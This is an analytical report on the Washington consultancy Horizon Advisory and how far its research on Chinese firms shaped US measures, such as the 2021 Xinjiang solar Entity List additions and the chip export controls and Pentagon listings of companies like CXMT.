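# Horizon Advisory's influence on US export controls, investment rules and AI policy towards China

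## What Horizon Advisory is and what it argues about China

Horizon Advisory is a small American consultancy that studies how the Chinese government uses companies, supply chains and technology to gain power over other countries. Its founders, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, read Chinese policy papers, company filings and news in the original language. From these sources, they have argued since about 2019 to congressional committees, federal agencies and newspapers that Beijing treats commercial technology as an instrument of the state. Over the same years the US government put Xinjiang solar suppliers on an export blacklist, restricted sales of advanced chips to China and limited American investment in Chinese technology firms. These measures resemble what the founders were recommending, but many other people were recommending them too, so the firm's influence is hard to judge.

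### The founders and their two platforms

De La Bruyère studied at Princeton and at Sciences Po in Paris. Picarsic studied at Harvard and then spent more than a decade running strategy projects for government bodies and for finance, aerospace and defence companies. De La Bruyère and Picarsic (2019) published *Building the China Dream*, a study of BYD, the Chinese maker of electric cars and buses, under the name Radarlock, which they described as a research organisation serving private and public bodies. Radarlock's relationship to Horizon Advisory is unclear. By 2020 de La Bruyère was appearing as a principal of Horizon Advisory before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress.

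In May 2020 both founders became senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute for foreign policy and national security, while keeping the consultancy. In the press release, *China Experts Emily de La Bruyére And Nate Picarsic Join...* (2020), FDD's chief executive praised their ability to turn Chinese-language sources into "actionable policies". Much of their later work on China carries FDD's name, so a congressional aide who read their argument in both an FDD paper and a Horizon Advisory report would have been reading the same two people each time.

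The firm's description of itself has shifted from a consultancy to something that sounds more like a product. FDD called it a strategy consulting group in 2020. De La Bruyère's USCC biography described it as "a geopolitical consultancy" for a 2023 hearing and as "a leading geopolitical and supply chain intelligence provider" by 2025.

### How they work

The BYD study is typical of the method. The solid part is arithmetic from the company's own filings. BYD acknowledged RMB 2.3 billion (about $328 million) of government support in 2018, and RMB 9.2 billion in total since 2007. De La Bruyère and Picarsic treat this as a minimum, partly because BYD books consumer subsidies for electric cars as ordinary income. They also found press releases announcing "strategic cooperation" in 2018 between BYD and the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, the country's largest base for missile research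 and production. They located BYD research centres in three industrial zones devoted to military-civil fusion, a policy explained below. The great merit of this method is that anyone who reads Chinese can check the evidence.

The inferences are less well supported. In 2019 BYD shared a state science prize for lithium batteries with, among others, a Shanghai university that answers to China's defence-industry regulator and a company that supplies AVIC, the state aircraft maker. The two researchers conclude from this that BYD's battery expertise "fuels a State military enterprise's technology". But the shared prize shows only that the winners worked on batteries together, not what, if anything, reached the military. An address in one of the zones is also weak evidence, because the researchers themselves say the Xi'an zone connects its companies to almost 1,000 universities and military units.

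The same gap appeared in 2022, when Horizon Advisory reported on Airbus. The firm counted at least ten Airbus legal entities in China, five of them joint ventures with state-owned partners that have military ties. POLITICO's *EU champion Airbus has deep links to Chinese military industrial complex* (2022) covered the findings but added that there was no indication of any Airbus technology ending up with the Chinese military. The founders could fairly answer that such a transfer would never appear in a press release, and that outsiders can see only the ties. Even if they are right, they are measuring exposure to the Chinese military, and readers have to infer any harm.

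### Who pays, and who gains

The firm's clients are mostly unknown. FDD spoke in 2020 of "decisionmakers across industry and government" and mentioned briefings to the US Chamber of Commerce and to several federal agencies, but named no customer. Horizon Advisory paid for the Airbus report itself, according to POLITICO. It is less clear who funded the BYD study. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which campaigns for domestic industry, hosted the study on its website and used it, along with a companion Radarlock report on the Chinese rail-car maker CRRC, to lobby Congress. The group's press release, *Congress Must Act After New Evidence Links CRRC and BYD...*, does not mention who commissioned either report.

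Horizon Advisory vets supply chains for customers who want to know which suppliers have troublesome ties to China. *The Chip Risk Monitor* advertises one such service, for microelectronics. Rules that penalise those ties make the vetting more valuable, and the firm recommends such rules. *Supply Chain Resilience in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2022), a slide deck on Pentagon purchasing, urged the department to require screening of "nth tier" suppliers, meaning suppliers of suppliers at any remove. It also urged the Pentagon to count Chinese capital and Chinese customers as risks, where existing reviews looked mainly at foreign ownership or control. Under those rules, a contractor would have to trace its chips back to the source of the silicon, and would probably pay another company to do the tracing.

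Picarsic manages Futura, a fund for early-stage industrial innovation, according to Townhall's *About Nathan Picarsic*. This gives him a second possible interest, because restrictions on Chinese suppliers would help any Futura companies that compete with them. The biography does not list the fund's holdings.

The interest matters more for the recommendations, where the founders choose how much screening is enough, than for the research. None of this makes the research wrong, because the accuracy of a subsidy figure taken from an annual report does not depend on who cites it.

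### The argument in four steps

The founders set out their reasoning most fully in *Commanding Heights* (2023), which carries FDD's name. It is a statement for the record, which is written testimony that a committee accepts from someone who does not appear at the hearing. The founders think copying foreign technology may be China's lasting strategy. They dispute what they call the conventional view, that China copies because it is behind and will compete by inventing once it has caught up.

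1. **China acquires technology abroad instead of inventing it.** Foreign laboratories and companies bear the cost and risk of invention, and China collects the result through joint research, investment and trade. As one sign of official commitment the founders cite a special office of the science ministry, which launched 677 international cooperation projects between 2001 and 2005.

2. **It puts its effort into applying that technology at scale.** Here China has real advantages: relatively cheap labour, regulators who can overlook safety and environmental hazards, and a home market large enough to attract foreign firms along with their know-how.

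3. **Market share creates foreign dependence.** The founders quote Chen Jinming, of China's economic planning agency, writing that in some strategic markets "market share is more important than short term profit". They trace the idea to a doctrine of 1981 called "Two Markets, Two Resources", under which, on their reading, China keeps its own supply chains complete and fairly closed while gaining influence over everyone else's. Dependence also helps China to extract more foreign technology, so the process feeds itself.

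4. **Military-civil fusion turns the commercial position into military power.** Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, money and people between its civilian economy and its armed forces. An older policy had encouraged military enterprises to make civilian goods as well. Under fusion, resources run both ways, and a civilian company's position abroad can itself become a means of pressure. The founders put this very strongly: "Military and civilian are different only in name."

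If Horizon Advisory is right, US spending on more basic research partly subsidises China, which waits to use the results. Blacklisting companies one at a time would also fail, because another firm would replace each one blacklisted.

Research-spending figures help decide between the two views. If copying were a stopgap, the share of Chinese research money going to basic science should rise as Chinese laboratories improve. The founders report that it has not. By their figures, which come from China's science ministry, about 10 percent of research and development spending goes to basic research, a share that has been largely constant for 20 years. Other developed economies, they write, spend "upwards of 70 percent" on basic research "in particular fields".

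Both numbers are the founders' own claims, and the comparison is poor because it sets China's overall ratio against selected fields elsewhere. The founders write in their note on the data that basic and applied research together made up slightly over half of US federal research and development spending in 2018, with development taking 47 percent, so basic research alone cannot have come near 70 percent. China's constant ratio is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the founders say that the country's total science spending rose dramatically over the same two decades, and a steady tenth of a much larger budget pays for much more basic research.

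In a note printed by FDD, the founders caution that absolute figures from the Chinese government need "a grain of salt", though the trends and ratios "may be telling". They also say that Chinese statistics do not follow the conventional definitions of basic and applied research. This weakens their argument more than they acknowledge, because a mismatch of definitions would make a ratio between the two categories unreliable.

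They also offer evidence that doesn't depend on the spending data. Between 2000 and 2020, the science ministry gave national prizes to about 200 researchers and teams a year. Most of the prizes were in a category close to experimental development, and the fewest were in the category closest to basic research. This suggests that applied work carries more prestige in Chinese science than basic research does.

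The quotations are less convincing. One of the main quotations comes from a 2011 article on the "Internet of Things" industry by Qiaohai Shu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wrote that Chinese innovation "cannot catch up with the developed countries in the West" and that applying technology was the safer choice. Another comes from a 2005 doctoral dissertation. These scholars were advising a country that was then far behind, and their words fit the conventional view, that China borrows until it no longer needs to, about as well as they fit the founders' view.

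The claim about dependence is stronger because it does not rely on any of this. A country that dominates a supply chain has leverage over its customers whether or not it invented the product.

### The American instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations to which Americans need a licence to export specified goods, software and technology. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and other departments decides who goes on it. The list restricts sales to an organisation but doesn't stop anyone from buying its products. It is an entity-based control because it applies to named organisations. Horizon Advisory's founders want more sector-based controls, which cover a whole field of technology whoever the buyer is.

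The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, also called the Section 1260H list after the legal provision that requires it. It names companies that the department judges to work with China's military. After a June 2026 update, it covered 188 firms, including BYD, Alibaba and Baidu. Small Wars Journal's *The Pentagon's 1260H List* (2026) stresses that a listing is not itself a sanction. The main direct effect on a listed company is lost business with the Pentagon. BYD, for example, is shut out of future Pentagon contracts, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon labels Chinese electric car maker BYD as state actor* (2026).

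The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules took effect in January 2025. They ban some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence, and require investors to report some others.

### What would count as influence

The best evidence that Horizon Advisory affected a decision is an official document that cites its work, or the founders' work under another name. A policy that matches one of their proposals without citing it is weaker evidence, and a policy that only came after one of their publications is the weakest.

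The overlap between Radarlock's study of BYD and the Pentagon's reasons for listing the company is weak evidence that the study influenced the decision. The study, published in October 2019, discussed China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology at length. When the Pentagon listed BYD in June 2026, its stated reasons included an indirect affiliation with that ministry, the Washington Examiner reported. But the law behind the list names affiliation with the ministry as a ground for listing, so any analyst applying the law would have looked for the same facts.

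Even when a policy matches a proposal, the policy may have come first. When the Alliance for American Manufacturing cited the Radarlock reports in urging Congress to deny federal transit money to BYD and CRRC, the Senate had already passed such a ban. The two researchers gave new material to a campaign that already had a bill. Three other organisations joined the Alliance at a Capitol Hill briefing on the subject.

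A match between Horizon Advisory's proposals and US policy is evidence of influence only to the extent that it would have been unlikely without the firm. If Congress would have acted nine times out of ten anyway, its action is very weak evidence of the firm's influence, however closely the wording agrees. This is often roughly the situation, because many groups are pressing for tougher rules on China.

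Citations are also imperfect evidence of influence, because an official may cite a report to support a decision already made. The founders have briefed a range of agencies privately, and such briefings may leave no public record, so the absence of a citation does not rule out influence.

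## The Xinjiang solar report and the Entity List additions of June 2021

Most solar panels depend on polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. *In Broad Daylight* (Murphy and Elimä, 2021), a Sheffield Hallam University study, estimates that about 45 percent of the world's solar-grade supply in 2020 came from Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where the government has interned Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in camps. Horizon Advisory's founders reported signs of forced labour at five solar companies, and about five and a half months later BIS put units of three of them on the Entity List. But Xinjiang had only four polysilicon producers, so this overlap is weaker evidence of Horizon's influence than it may seem.

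### The report and its date

The report became public in January 2021. *Chinese Solar Companies Tied to Use of Forced Labor* (Swanson and Buckley, 2021) described it in the New York Times on 8 January. Four days later the Alliance for American Manufacturing, the domestic-industry lobby that had used the BYD study, publicised it in *New Report* (2021). But Greentech Media's *Solar Industry Pushed to Examine Supply Chain After Reports of Forced Labor*, published after 14 January, still called the report "forthcoming", and in April *China's Solar Dominance Presents Biden With an Ugly Dilemma* (Swanson and Plumer, 2021) dated it to "last year". The founders probably finished it around the end of 2020 and showed it to reporters before releasing it more widely.

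S&P Global (2021) noted that its own reporters had covered the solar industry's reliance on Xinjiang before Horizon Advisory's report. The Solar Energy Industries Association, the American trade group, had also urged its members in October 2020 to move their supply chains out of the region.

Horizon Advisory named four polysilicon producers (GCL-Poly, East Hope, Daqo and Xinte) and the panel maker Jinko Solar. The founders drew on Chinese news reports and government announcements suggesting that these companies had accepted workers the state had moved from poor parts of Xinjiang. Chinese officials call this "labour transfer" and describe it as poverty relief. The founders also reported that companies were helping with "re-education" programmes that, in words the Alliance for American Manufacturing quoted, "impose political and military training" on minorities.

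The evidence was stronger for some companies than for others. According to S&P Global, the founders cited a local agency's report that a Jinko subsidiary qualified for subsidies for "absorbing" labourers, and they wrote that GCL-Poly had received labour transfers. Their case against Daqo relied on its ties to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a state-run paramilitary organisation that also runs cities, farms and companies. Reporters disagreed on whether anyone had linked Daqo to the transfers. Swanson and Plumer included it among the companies that Horizon Advisory's sources implicated, while Murtaugh, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Secrecy and Abuse Claims Haunt China's Solar Factories in Xinjiang*, called it the only producer in the region that researchers had not linked to the programme.

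Picarsic went further than the documents when he told Greentech Media that "rampant" was possibly the right word for the problem. He reasoned that a few Chinese firms dominate the early stages of production. That is a good reason to think tainted material spreads widely, but it is not evidence about how any other plant treats its workers.

Picarsic told S&P Global that the firm received no outside funding for the report. Even if no sponsor paid for it, the firm had a general interest in selling supply-chain checks.

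### What the documents can prove

Company announcements and official notices are good evidence that transfers happened, because companies have little reason to invent a programme that foreign customers would dislike. Companies do have a reason to exaggerate its size, since Chinese officials reward participation, and Murphy and Elimä warn that such sources may inflate successes. According to Murtaugh and colleagues, GCL-Poly stated in a 2019 report that it had accepted 121 poor minority workers from southern Xinjiang. Murphy and Elimä read the figure more cautiously, as 121 minority recruits of whom only some came through transfers.

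The documents cannot show whether a particular worker was free to refuse, or what happened to workers inside the plant. A cheerful state-media story about a new factory worker would leave out any threats. Journalists could not find out either. When two Bloomberg reporters visited Xinjiang in March 2021, agents followed them for three days and every factory turned them away. Outside Xinte's plant, some workers stopped to listen to their questions, but all said the company would not let them speak to outsiders.

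The argument therefore also assumes that hardly anyone in Xinjiang could safely turn down a transfer. The evidence for this is strong, but it concerns the government's programme as a whole. Murphy and Elimä cite a 2018 county directive under which officials scored each resident and deducted points from those unwilling to train or slow to look for work. They also cite a 2020 paper in which the government blamed "terrorists, separatists, and religious extremists" for inciting people to refuse such help. In a region with mass internment, a villager could reasonably conclude that refusing was dangerous.

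The International Labour Organization defines forced labour as work that someone does involuntarily and under threat of a penalty. The threat can come from the state, so a factory could be using forced labour even if its managers never threatened anyone. Murphy and Elimä therefore treat participation in the transfers as forced labour in itself. They accept that some people might have chosen to go, but no one could identify them from a recruitment notice.

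### The denials

Jinko's spokesman said the company had reviewed the claims and "found that they do not demonstrate forced labor in our facilities". This does not address the argument that the workers' recruitment was itself coercive, though it is hard to fault if read literally, because the claims were mostly about how workers came to the facilities. In a letter to customers on 8 January, which Greentech Media obtained, a Jinko general manager called the report "false and misleading" but added that the company had worked to move supply for the American market outside Xinjiang.

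The Chinese Embassy in Washington called forced labour in Xinjiang "a rumor created by a few anti-China media and organizations" and said that all workers there sign contracts under Chinese labour law. Rune Steenberg, a Xinjiang specialist in Berlin, told Murtaugh and colleagues that people in the programme were not free to decline these contracts.

Daqo gave the most specific answer. Zhang Longgen, a vice chairman of its Xinjiang unit, told the party-owned Global Times that workers could quit if they wanted. The newspaper reported that 18 of the unit's 1,934 workers came from ethnic minorities and that none were Uyghur. If the figure is right, under 1 percent of the workforce could have been transferred minority workers. However, the figure comes from the company and does not cover its suppliers.

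Zhang also argued that polysilicon plants need little labour. Jenny Chase, a solar analyst at BloombergNEF, said wages are so small a part of the cost of polysilicon that using unwilling, unskilled workers would save little. Murphy and Elimä reply that companies gained instead through subsidies and official favour. They also found that silicon producers further up the supply chain had advertised for people to crush silicon by hand, at about 40 yuan a ton, so at least that stage had plenty of unskilled work.

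### The Sheffield Hallam study

Murphy and Elimä published their Sheffield Hallam study in May 2021. Their team examined more than 30 companies, from quartz mines to panel makers, and found that 11 took part in labour transfers. It also identified another 90 companies, in China and abroad, with affected supply chains. The chapters on these companies do not mention Horizon Advisory, and the notes on Hoshine, Daqo and GCL-Poly cite mainly company filings, official notices and state media. The study used the same kind of evidence as Horizon Advisory's report but documented it in far more detail.

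Its main addition was Hoshine, the world's largest producer of metallurgical-grade silicon, the raw material for polysilicon. In 2017 a local labour bureau announced that it had adjusted the training of 9,800 "surplus" rural workers to suit Hoshine, which wanted 5,000. State media reported on a married couple who had seven acres of grapes. Officials gave them Chinese lessons and welding training, transferred the rights to their land to the state, and sent them to a Hoshine factory more than 50 kilometres away. The couple left behind their children and ill parents.

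Hoshine also claimed most of the big polysilicon makers as customers. Bernreuter Research's *New report reveals the PV industry's deep ties to forced labor* called this probably the study's "most startling finding", because Hoshine supplied all of the world's top eight producers if its customer list was accurate.

The evidence on the five companies that Horizon Advisory had named was uneven. Murphy and Elimä found that East Hope had reported at least 235 transferred workers in March 2020, and that Jinko had received a subsidy that July for accepting forty "poor labourers" from southern Xinjiang. They could show heavy involvement only by Xinte's parent company, TBEA, and not by Xinte itself. The only evidence they found on Daqo's own plant was a mention of subsidies for "labour placements" in a share prospectus. Daqo replied that the Chinese term meant helping people to settle, and that the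 subsidies were for attracting skilled workers to a remote region.

### The measures of June 2021

On 23 and 24 June 2021, BIS added five organisations to the Entity List, Customs and Border Protection ordered its officers to detain goods containing Hoshine's silica products, and the Labor Department added Chinese polysilicon to its list of goods made with forced labour. The Federal Register's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) lists the five organisations.

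| Organisation | Among the five companies Horizon Advisory named | Added to the Entity List in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GCL-Poly | Yes | Yes, through Xinjiang GCL New Energy Material Technology |
| East Hope | Yes | Yes, through Xinjiang East Hope Nonferrous Metals |
| Daqo | Yes | Yes, through Xinjiang Daqo New Energy |
| Xinte | Yes | No |
| Jinko Solar | Yes | No |
| Hoshine | No | Yes, through Hoshine Silicon Industry (Shanshan) |
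| XPCC | No, though the report discussed its ties to Daqo | Yes |

BIS gave no reason for leaving out Xinte and Jinko. The strength of the published evidence does not explain its choices, since the evidence that Jinko took transferred workers was more specific than the evidence against Daqo. The interagency committee that decides on listings may have had other information, or it may have given more weight to Daqo's ties to the XPCC.

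The committee had to find "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that each organisation was acting against American interests. BIS did not publish those facts or cite any outside research in the notice. The Commerce Department's press release, *Commerce Department Adds Five Chinese Entities to the Entity List*, and the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) on the June measures did not credit any either.

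Customs officials said their own investigation had identified two signs of forced labour at Hoshine, "intimidation and threats, and restriction of movement", according to the government statement that Human Trafficking Search reposted as *Withhold Release Order on Silica-Based Products Made by Forced Labor in Xinjiang* (2021). These signs rarely appear in recruitment notices, so officials either had other evidence or reasoned from the transfer programme as a whole, as Murphy and Elimä did.

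### Why the customs order mattered more

The Entity List restricts only sales to an organisation, so it was an indirect tool against solar goods that Americans buy. BIS would by default refuse licences to supply the five organisations with most items, but this could hurt a polysilicon plant only as far as it needed American equipment, software or materials. An American developer could still import a panel made with Daqo's polysilicon.

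The customs order applied to imports. Customs can issue such an order when information "reasonably but not conclusively" indicates forced labour, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *US takes actions targeting Chinese solar products made with forced labor* explains, so officials did not have to prove that it had taken place. Hoshine's direct sales to the United States came to only about $6 million over two and a half years, according to customs figures reported in Crowell & Moring's *CBP Issues Withhold Release Order (WRO) on Certain Silica-Based Products* (2021). But the order also covered anything derived from Hoshine's silica products, no matter which company made it or where, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Provides Guidance on Silica Import Detention Order* sets out. Hoshine supplied more than a third of Daqo's raw materials, so a panel maker that bought from Daqo now risked having its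 panels detained.

To release a detained shipment, an importer had to supply a certificate of origin and an audit of the supply chain. This is difficult for solar panels because wafer makers often blend polysilicon from several suppliers. Manufacturers could also easily get around the order by sending panels without Xinjiang material to the United States and selling the others elsewhere. Dustin Mulvaney, an environmental studies professor, had predicted in April that if only a couple of countries acted, the result would be "a reshuffling of the supply chain, nothing more".

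### How much credit Horizon Advisory deserves

No agency cited Horizon Advisory, so the most direct evidence of its influence is missing. The overlap between the companies it named and those the government listed tells us very little, because the firm had named every polysilicon producer in Xinjiang, and any three the government picked would have been on its list. The only other company it named was Jinko, which BIS did not list.

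The other two organisations on the Entity List don't strengthen the evidence for the firm's influence. The Treasury had already sanctioned the XPCC in July 2020. Hoshine, the target of the more important measure, was not among the five companies the firm named, but it was at the centre of the Sheffield Hallam study, which covered all five organisations that BIS listed. Judged by matching names, Murphy and Elimä have a better claim to influence than the firm, but not a strong one, because anyone tracing polysilicon back to its raw material would soon have found the largest supplier. Their study also came out only about six weeks before the order, and customs may well have been investigating Hoshine before then.

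Other researchers had reached similar conclusions from similar sources. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher based in Minnesota, found many of the documents on labour transfers by searching Google and Baidu, and Murtaugh and colleagues report that his findings were consistent with those of S&P Global and Horizon Advisory. The US government was also already restricting trade over abuses in Xinjiang. By mid-January 2021, BIS had listed 48 Chinese organisations over the abuses, customs had banned the region's cotton and tomatoes, and the House had passed a bill against imports from the region. Even without Horizon Advisory's work, officials would have had most of the evidence and most of their reasons to act.

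The firm helped get solar into the news early. Its report was the basis of a New York Times story four months before the Sheffield Hallam study, and Jinko responded to it in a letter to customers. The article by Murtaugh and colleagues, which includes Picarsic's comments, is in the record of an April 2021 House hearing. This shows that the firm's work reached Congress before the June measures, but not that it changed what BIS or customs did.

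## Semiconductor export controls and the House Select Committee

No agency cited Horizon Advisory when it acted against the solar companies, but a congressional committee cited the firm's founders on semiconductors. De La Bruyère and Picarsic submitted *Commanding Heights*, a statement under FDD's name, to the House Select Committee on 26 July 2023. That December the committee cited it in *Reset, Prevent, Build*, a U.S. House of Representatives (2023) report on economic competition with China. This is the clearest documented link between the founders and US chip policy, although the committee used only one sentence from the statement, which someone else had written.

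### What the committee borrowed

The citation supports a finding that American export controls have adapted too slowly to new technology and to military-civil fusion. The committee introduces the founders as FDD senior fellows, without mentioning Horizon Advisory. It then repeats a Chinese scholar's statement, which they had quoted, that "the military is for civilian use, the civilian is military" and that the two are fused. The committee takes this to mean that "no line exists between civilian and military technological development."

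The scholar is Ma Qingfeng, who wrote the sentence in a 2013 study of the defence economy at Henan University. The founders name him in an endnote, but the committee gives neither his name nor the date, so its readers could not tell that the sentence was ten years old. Nor could they tell from one sentence whether Ma was describing China as it was or as he thought it should be.

The committee's interpretation goes further than the quotation, since two things can be fused in many places and still be separate in others. It is closer to the founders' own claim that military and civilian are "different only in name", so the committee's staff may have adopted some of the founders' interpretation too.

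The committee, however, based its policy conclusion on what it had heard from Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of export administration. She had told it that military-civil fusion required "stronger export controls targeting advanced commercial items" with military uses. The Commerce Department had therefore already accepted the founders' point, and their statement only illustrated an argument that didn't depend on it. The committee also quotes many other witnesses in the report, so being cited there is not a sign of unusual standing.

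### From companies to sectors

The founders' own proposal went further than the borrowed sentence. They wanted BIS to move from entity-based to sector-based controls. They called entity-based controls "ineffective" and "a game of whack-a-mole", because other companies replace each one that is blacklisted.

The founders wanted BIS to choose which technologies to cover by starting from China's own definitions and the technologies that Chinese industrial policy favours. The idea is sensible, because Beijing's spending shows what it most wants to acquire. But Chinese plans cover much ordinary industry, and the founders did not estimate what American exporters would lose or explain how BIS should treat goods with mainly civilian uses.

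The committee similarly urged Congress to require "country-wide" controls on specific technologies, regardless of buyer or purpose. But it cited as its model the Biden administration's controls of 7 October 2022 on advanced semiconductors, which came more than nine months before the founders' statement. The committee's recommendations on export controls do not include the more distinctive part of the founders' proposal, the use of Chinese definitions, although its separate advice on investment does refer to China's five-year plan.

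Congress had taken up military-civil fusion before the founders wrote about it for a naval research symposium in 2019 and for FDD in 2021, though their work could in principle have influenced the October 2022 rules. WTTL Online's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee report criticizing BIS for neglecting two duties under the 2018 export control law: reviewing its licensing rules in light of military-civil fusion and identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies. According to the committee's majority staff, the review had led to no new controls, and the effort to identify technologies had led to no controls on foundational ones. In 2023 the founders called for a definition of emerging and foundational technology, which was partly a request that BIS do what the law had required since 2018.

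The USCC also made this argument in November 2023. It warned that military-civil fusion lets technology flow from China's commercial sector to its military and makes export controls hard to enforce, according to Roll Call's *China commission calls for stronger tech export controls* (2023). The commission's view was not wholly independent of Horizon Advisory's, because de La Bruyère had testified before it.

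### CXMT, the founders' example

The founders illustrated the weakness of entity-based controls with ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. By their account, it began in 2016 as the "506 Project" in Hefei (the capital of Anhui province, though they call it a province itself). The project drew on about 54 billion RMB of provincial money, backing from the central government's chip investment fund, and the expertise of managers from SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker. It became CXMT in 2018 and started mass production in 2019.

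BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, but the listing did not apply to a separate company that had benefited from SMIC's people. Extending each listing to subsidiaries would not have closed this gap in entity-based controls, because the link the founders describe is expertise, not ownership.

The founders also claim that CXMT is "closely integrated into China's military and surveillance systems" and that it supplies or partners with Huawei, the drone maker DJI and the camera maker Hikvision. They give no source for this passage, although the document has dozens of Chinese-language references. A maker of standard memory chips would probably have many large electronics firms as customers whether or not it had any military role.

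CXMT was a poor example of an overlooked company, because Congress had already named it in Section 5949 of the annual defence act, passed in December 2022. From December 2027, that section bars federal agencies from buying chips made by SMIC, CXMT or Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). The October 2022 controls could also apply to CXMT, because they restricted American equipment for Chinese factories making DRAM above a certain level of sophistication, whichever company owned the factory. CXMT shows why sector-based controls are useful, but BIS was already using them before the founders argued for them to the committee.

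The SMIC listing is usually linked to another analyst, James Mulvenon, who wrote a report on SMIC's military ties in 2020 for SOS International, a different contractor. BIS listed SMIC that December. As with the solar listings, the timing alone does not show that the report caused the decision, but it was one of the cases in which contractors besides the founders made similar arguments about particular companies.

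### On and nearly off the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon added CXMT to its Chinese military companies list in January 2025, about eighteen months after the founders' statement. The update also added Tencent and the battery maker CATL, bringing the list to 134 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US DoD adds CXMT, CATL, Tencent to list of companies*.

The Pentagon then nearly removed CXMT from its list. On 13 February 2026 a new version without CXMT or YMTC appeared on the Federal Register's website, as Military.com reported in *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026). It disappeared about half an hour later, with no explanation. It resurfaced the next morning, and the Pentagon retracted it again, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Pentagon's next update, published in June, included both companies. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute,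 a conservative think tank, welcomed this as a "re-addition", while Evertiq (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had kept CXMT on the list. Evertiq's description seems more accurate, because the Pentagon had withdrawn the version that omitted CXMT.

The listing has had more force since 30 June 2026, when a general ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect. Cleary Trade Watch (2026) expects the immediate impact to be limited because of the kinds of companies on the list. Further restrictions could apply from June 2027. Evertiq notes that banks, suppliers and customers may already be wary of listed companies.

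CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). The company says its chips are for civilian and commercial use. Notebookcheck reports that the Pentagon's published reason for the designation is a single clause, which states that CXMT is affiliated with China's industry ministry and its state-asset regulator. The clause omits the additional military-civil ties that appear in most other entries.

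The Pentagon's published reason for listing CXMT is much narrower than what the founders alleged in 2023. It cites no evidence that CXMT was integrated into military systems, so the listing does not confirm their strongest claim about the company. The Pentagon may hold classified evidence, or it may have relied on state affiliation because that was easier to prove.

The lawsuit could therefore test something close to the founders' premise. In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said it would show whether broad ties to the ministry or the regulator are enough to make a company military-linked. The story ran in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, is suing over its own listing. Shi thought that recent rulings on the sensor maker Hesai, DJI and the biotech firm WuXi AppTec showed judges were willing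 to examine the government's evidence. A win for CXMT would mean that the Pentagon's stated grounds were inadequate, but it would not prove that the company has no military customers.

### The Chip Risk Monitor

In an endnote to their statement's recommendations, the founders also directed readers to a new series of Horizon Advisory research products on Chinese industry, including semiconductors. Two months later the firm published the first scorecard of its Chip Risk Monitor, a regular assessment of Chinese chip companies.

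Horizon Advisory's *Monthly Note* (2023) divides the risk into two parts, each with two variables. "Objective risk" is how likely a company is to cause trouble under existing rules, and "contamination risk" is how likely that trouble is to spread through supply chains and capital flows outside China.

| Part of the score | Variables |
|---|---|
| Objective risk | Closeness to China's industrial policy; ties to its military and surveillance systems |
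| Contamination risk | Financial performance; global profile |

The design is reasonable because a company with strong military ties but no foreign customers poses little problem for an American manufacturer, and the second part accounts for that. But the methodology overview does not give the weights of the four variables or explain how the firm turns evidence about military ties into a number. It also reports no test of whether high scores predicted later sanctions or compliance failures. Customers therefore cannot reproduce a score or tell how much it would change under different weights.

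The first four companies were SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC, all well known to the US government. SMIC, Huawei and YMTC were on the Entity List, and the 2022 defence act named CXMT. A buyer would learn little from a high score for any of them. The method would be more useful for an obscure supplier, and the firm planned to expand to eight companies in the second month.

By February 2024 the monitor also carried policy arguments. Horizon Advisory's *Monthly Note* (2024) criticised a Commerce Department assessment of the American chip industry for focusing too much on "promote" measures, which help American industry, and too little on "protect" measures, such as export controls. The firm argued that the contest was as much about supply chains and market share in older chips as about inventing the best new ones. It also thought Washington was better at restricting technology than at picking companies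 to support, and cited Solyndra, a solar company that failed after receiving a federal loan guarantee.

Horizon Advisory based its complaint about enforcement partly on a word count. "Enforcement" appeared twice in the Commerce Department's 107-page document and 22 times in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's report on BIS, the agency that enforces export controls. The comparison proves little, because the Commerce document was mainly a survey of industry and the committee's report was a critique of BIS, as Horizon Advisory partly acknowledged.

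Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, is a much better example. The company said in September 2020 that it was still selling to Huawei, while its competitor Western Digital had stopped. It disclosed a proposed charging letter from BIS only in August 2022, and it paid a $300 million penalty in 2023. The penalty was large, but companies that obeyed the rules had by then been losing business to Seagate for years.

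Another of the note's examples suggests a weakness in the sector-based controls its founders prefer. Tencent's president told analysts in November 2023 that the company had stockpiled enough Nvidia AI chips to continue development despite new restrictions. Those restrictions covered a type of chip, not just named buyers. Sector-based controls can stop a substitute company from buying what a blacklisted one cannot, but they do not recover what China has already bought. They may also encourage stockpiling if buyers expect them.

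### Is there a line between civilian and military technology?

If there really were no line, every Chinese company would work with the military. Procurement records allow a partial check of this. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and institutes with long-standing military ties were prominent among the winners. But most of the organisations that won at least two contracts were companies with no declared state ownership, and many of these were young.

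The study supports the founders' view that the Chinese military buys from commercial companies, many of which a blacklist drawn up a few years earlier would have missed. It does not support the committee's claim that no line exists, because the military has to issue tenders and pay suppliers, and analysts can identify the companies that win. A company that appears in the records is in a different position from one that never does, even if secrecy makes the records incomplete. The study covers AI contracts, so it reveals little about a memory chip maker.

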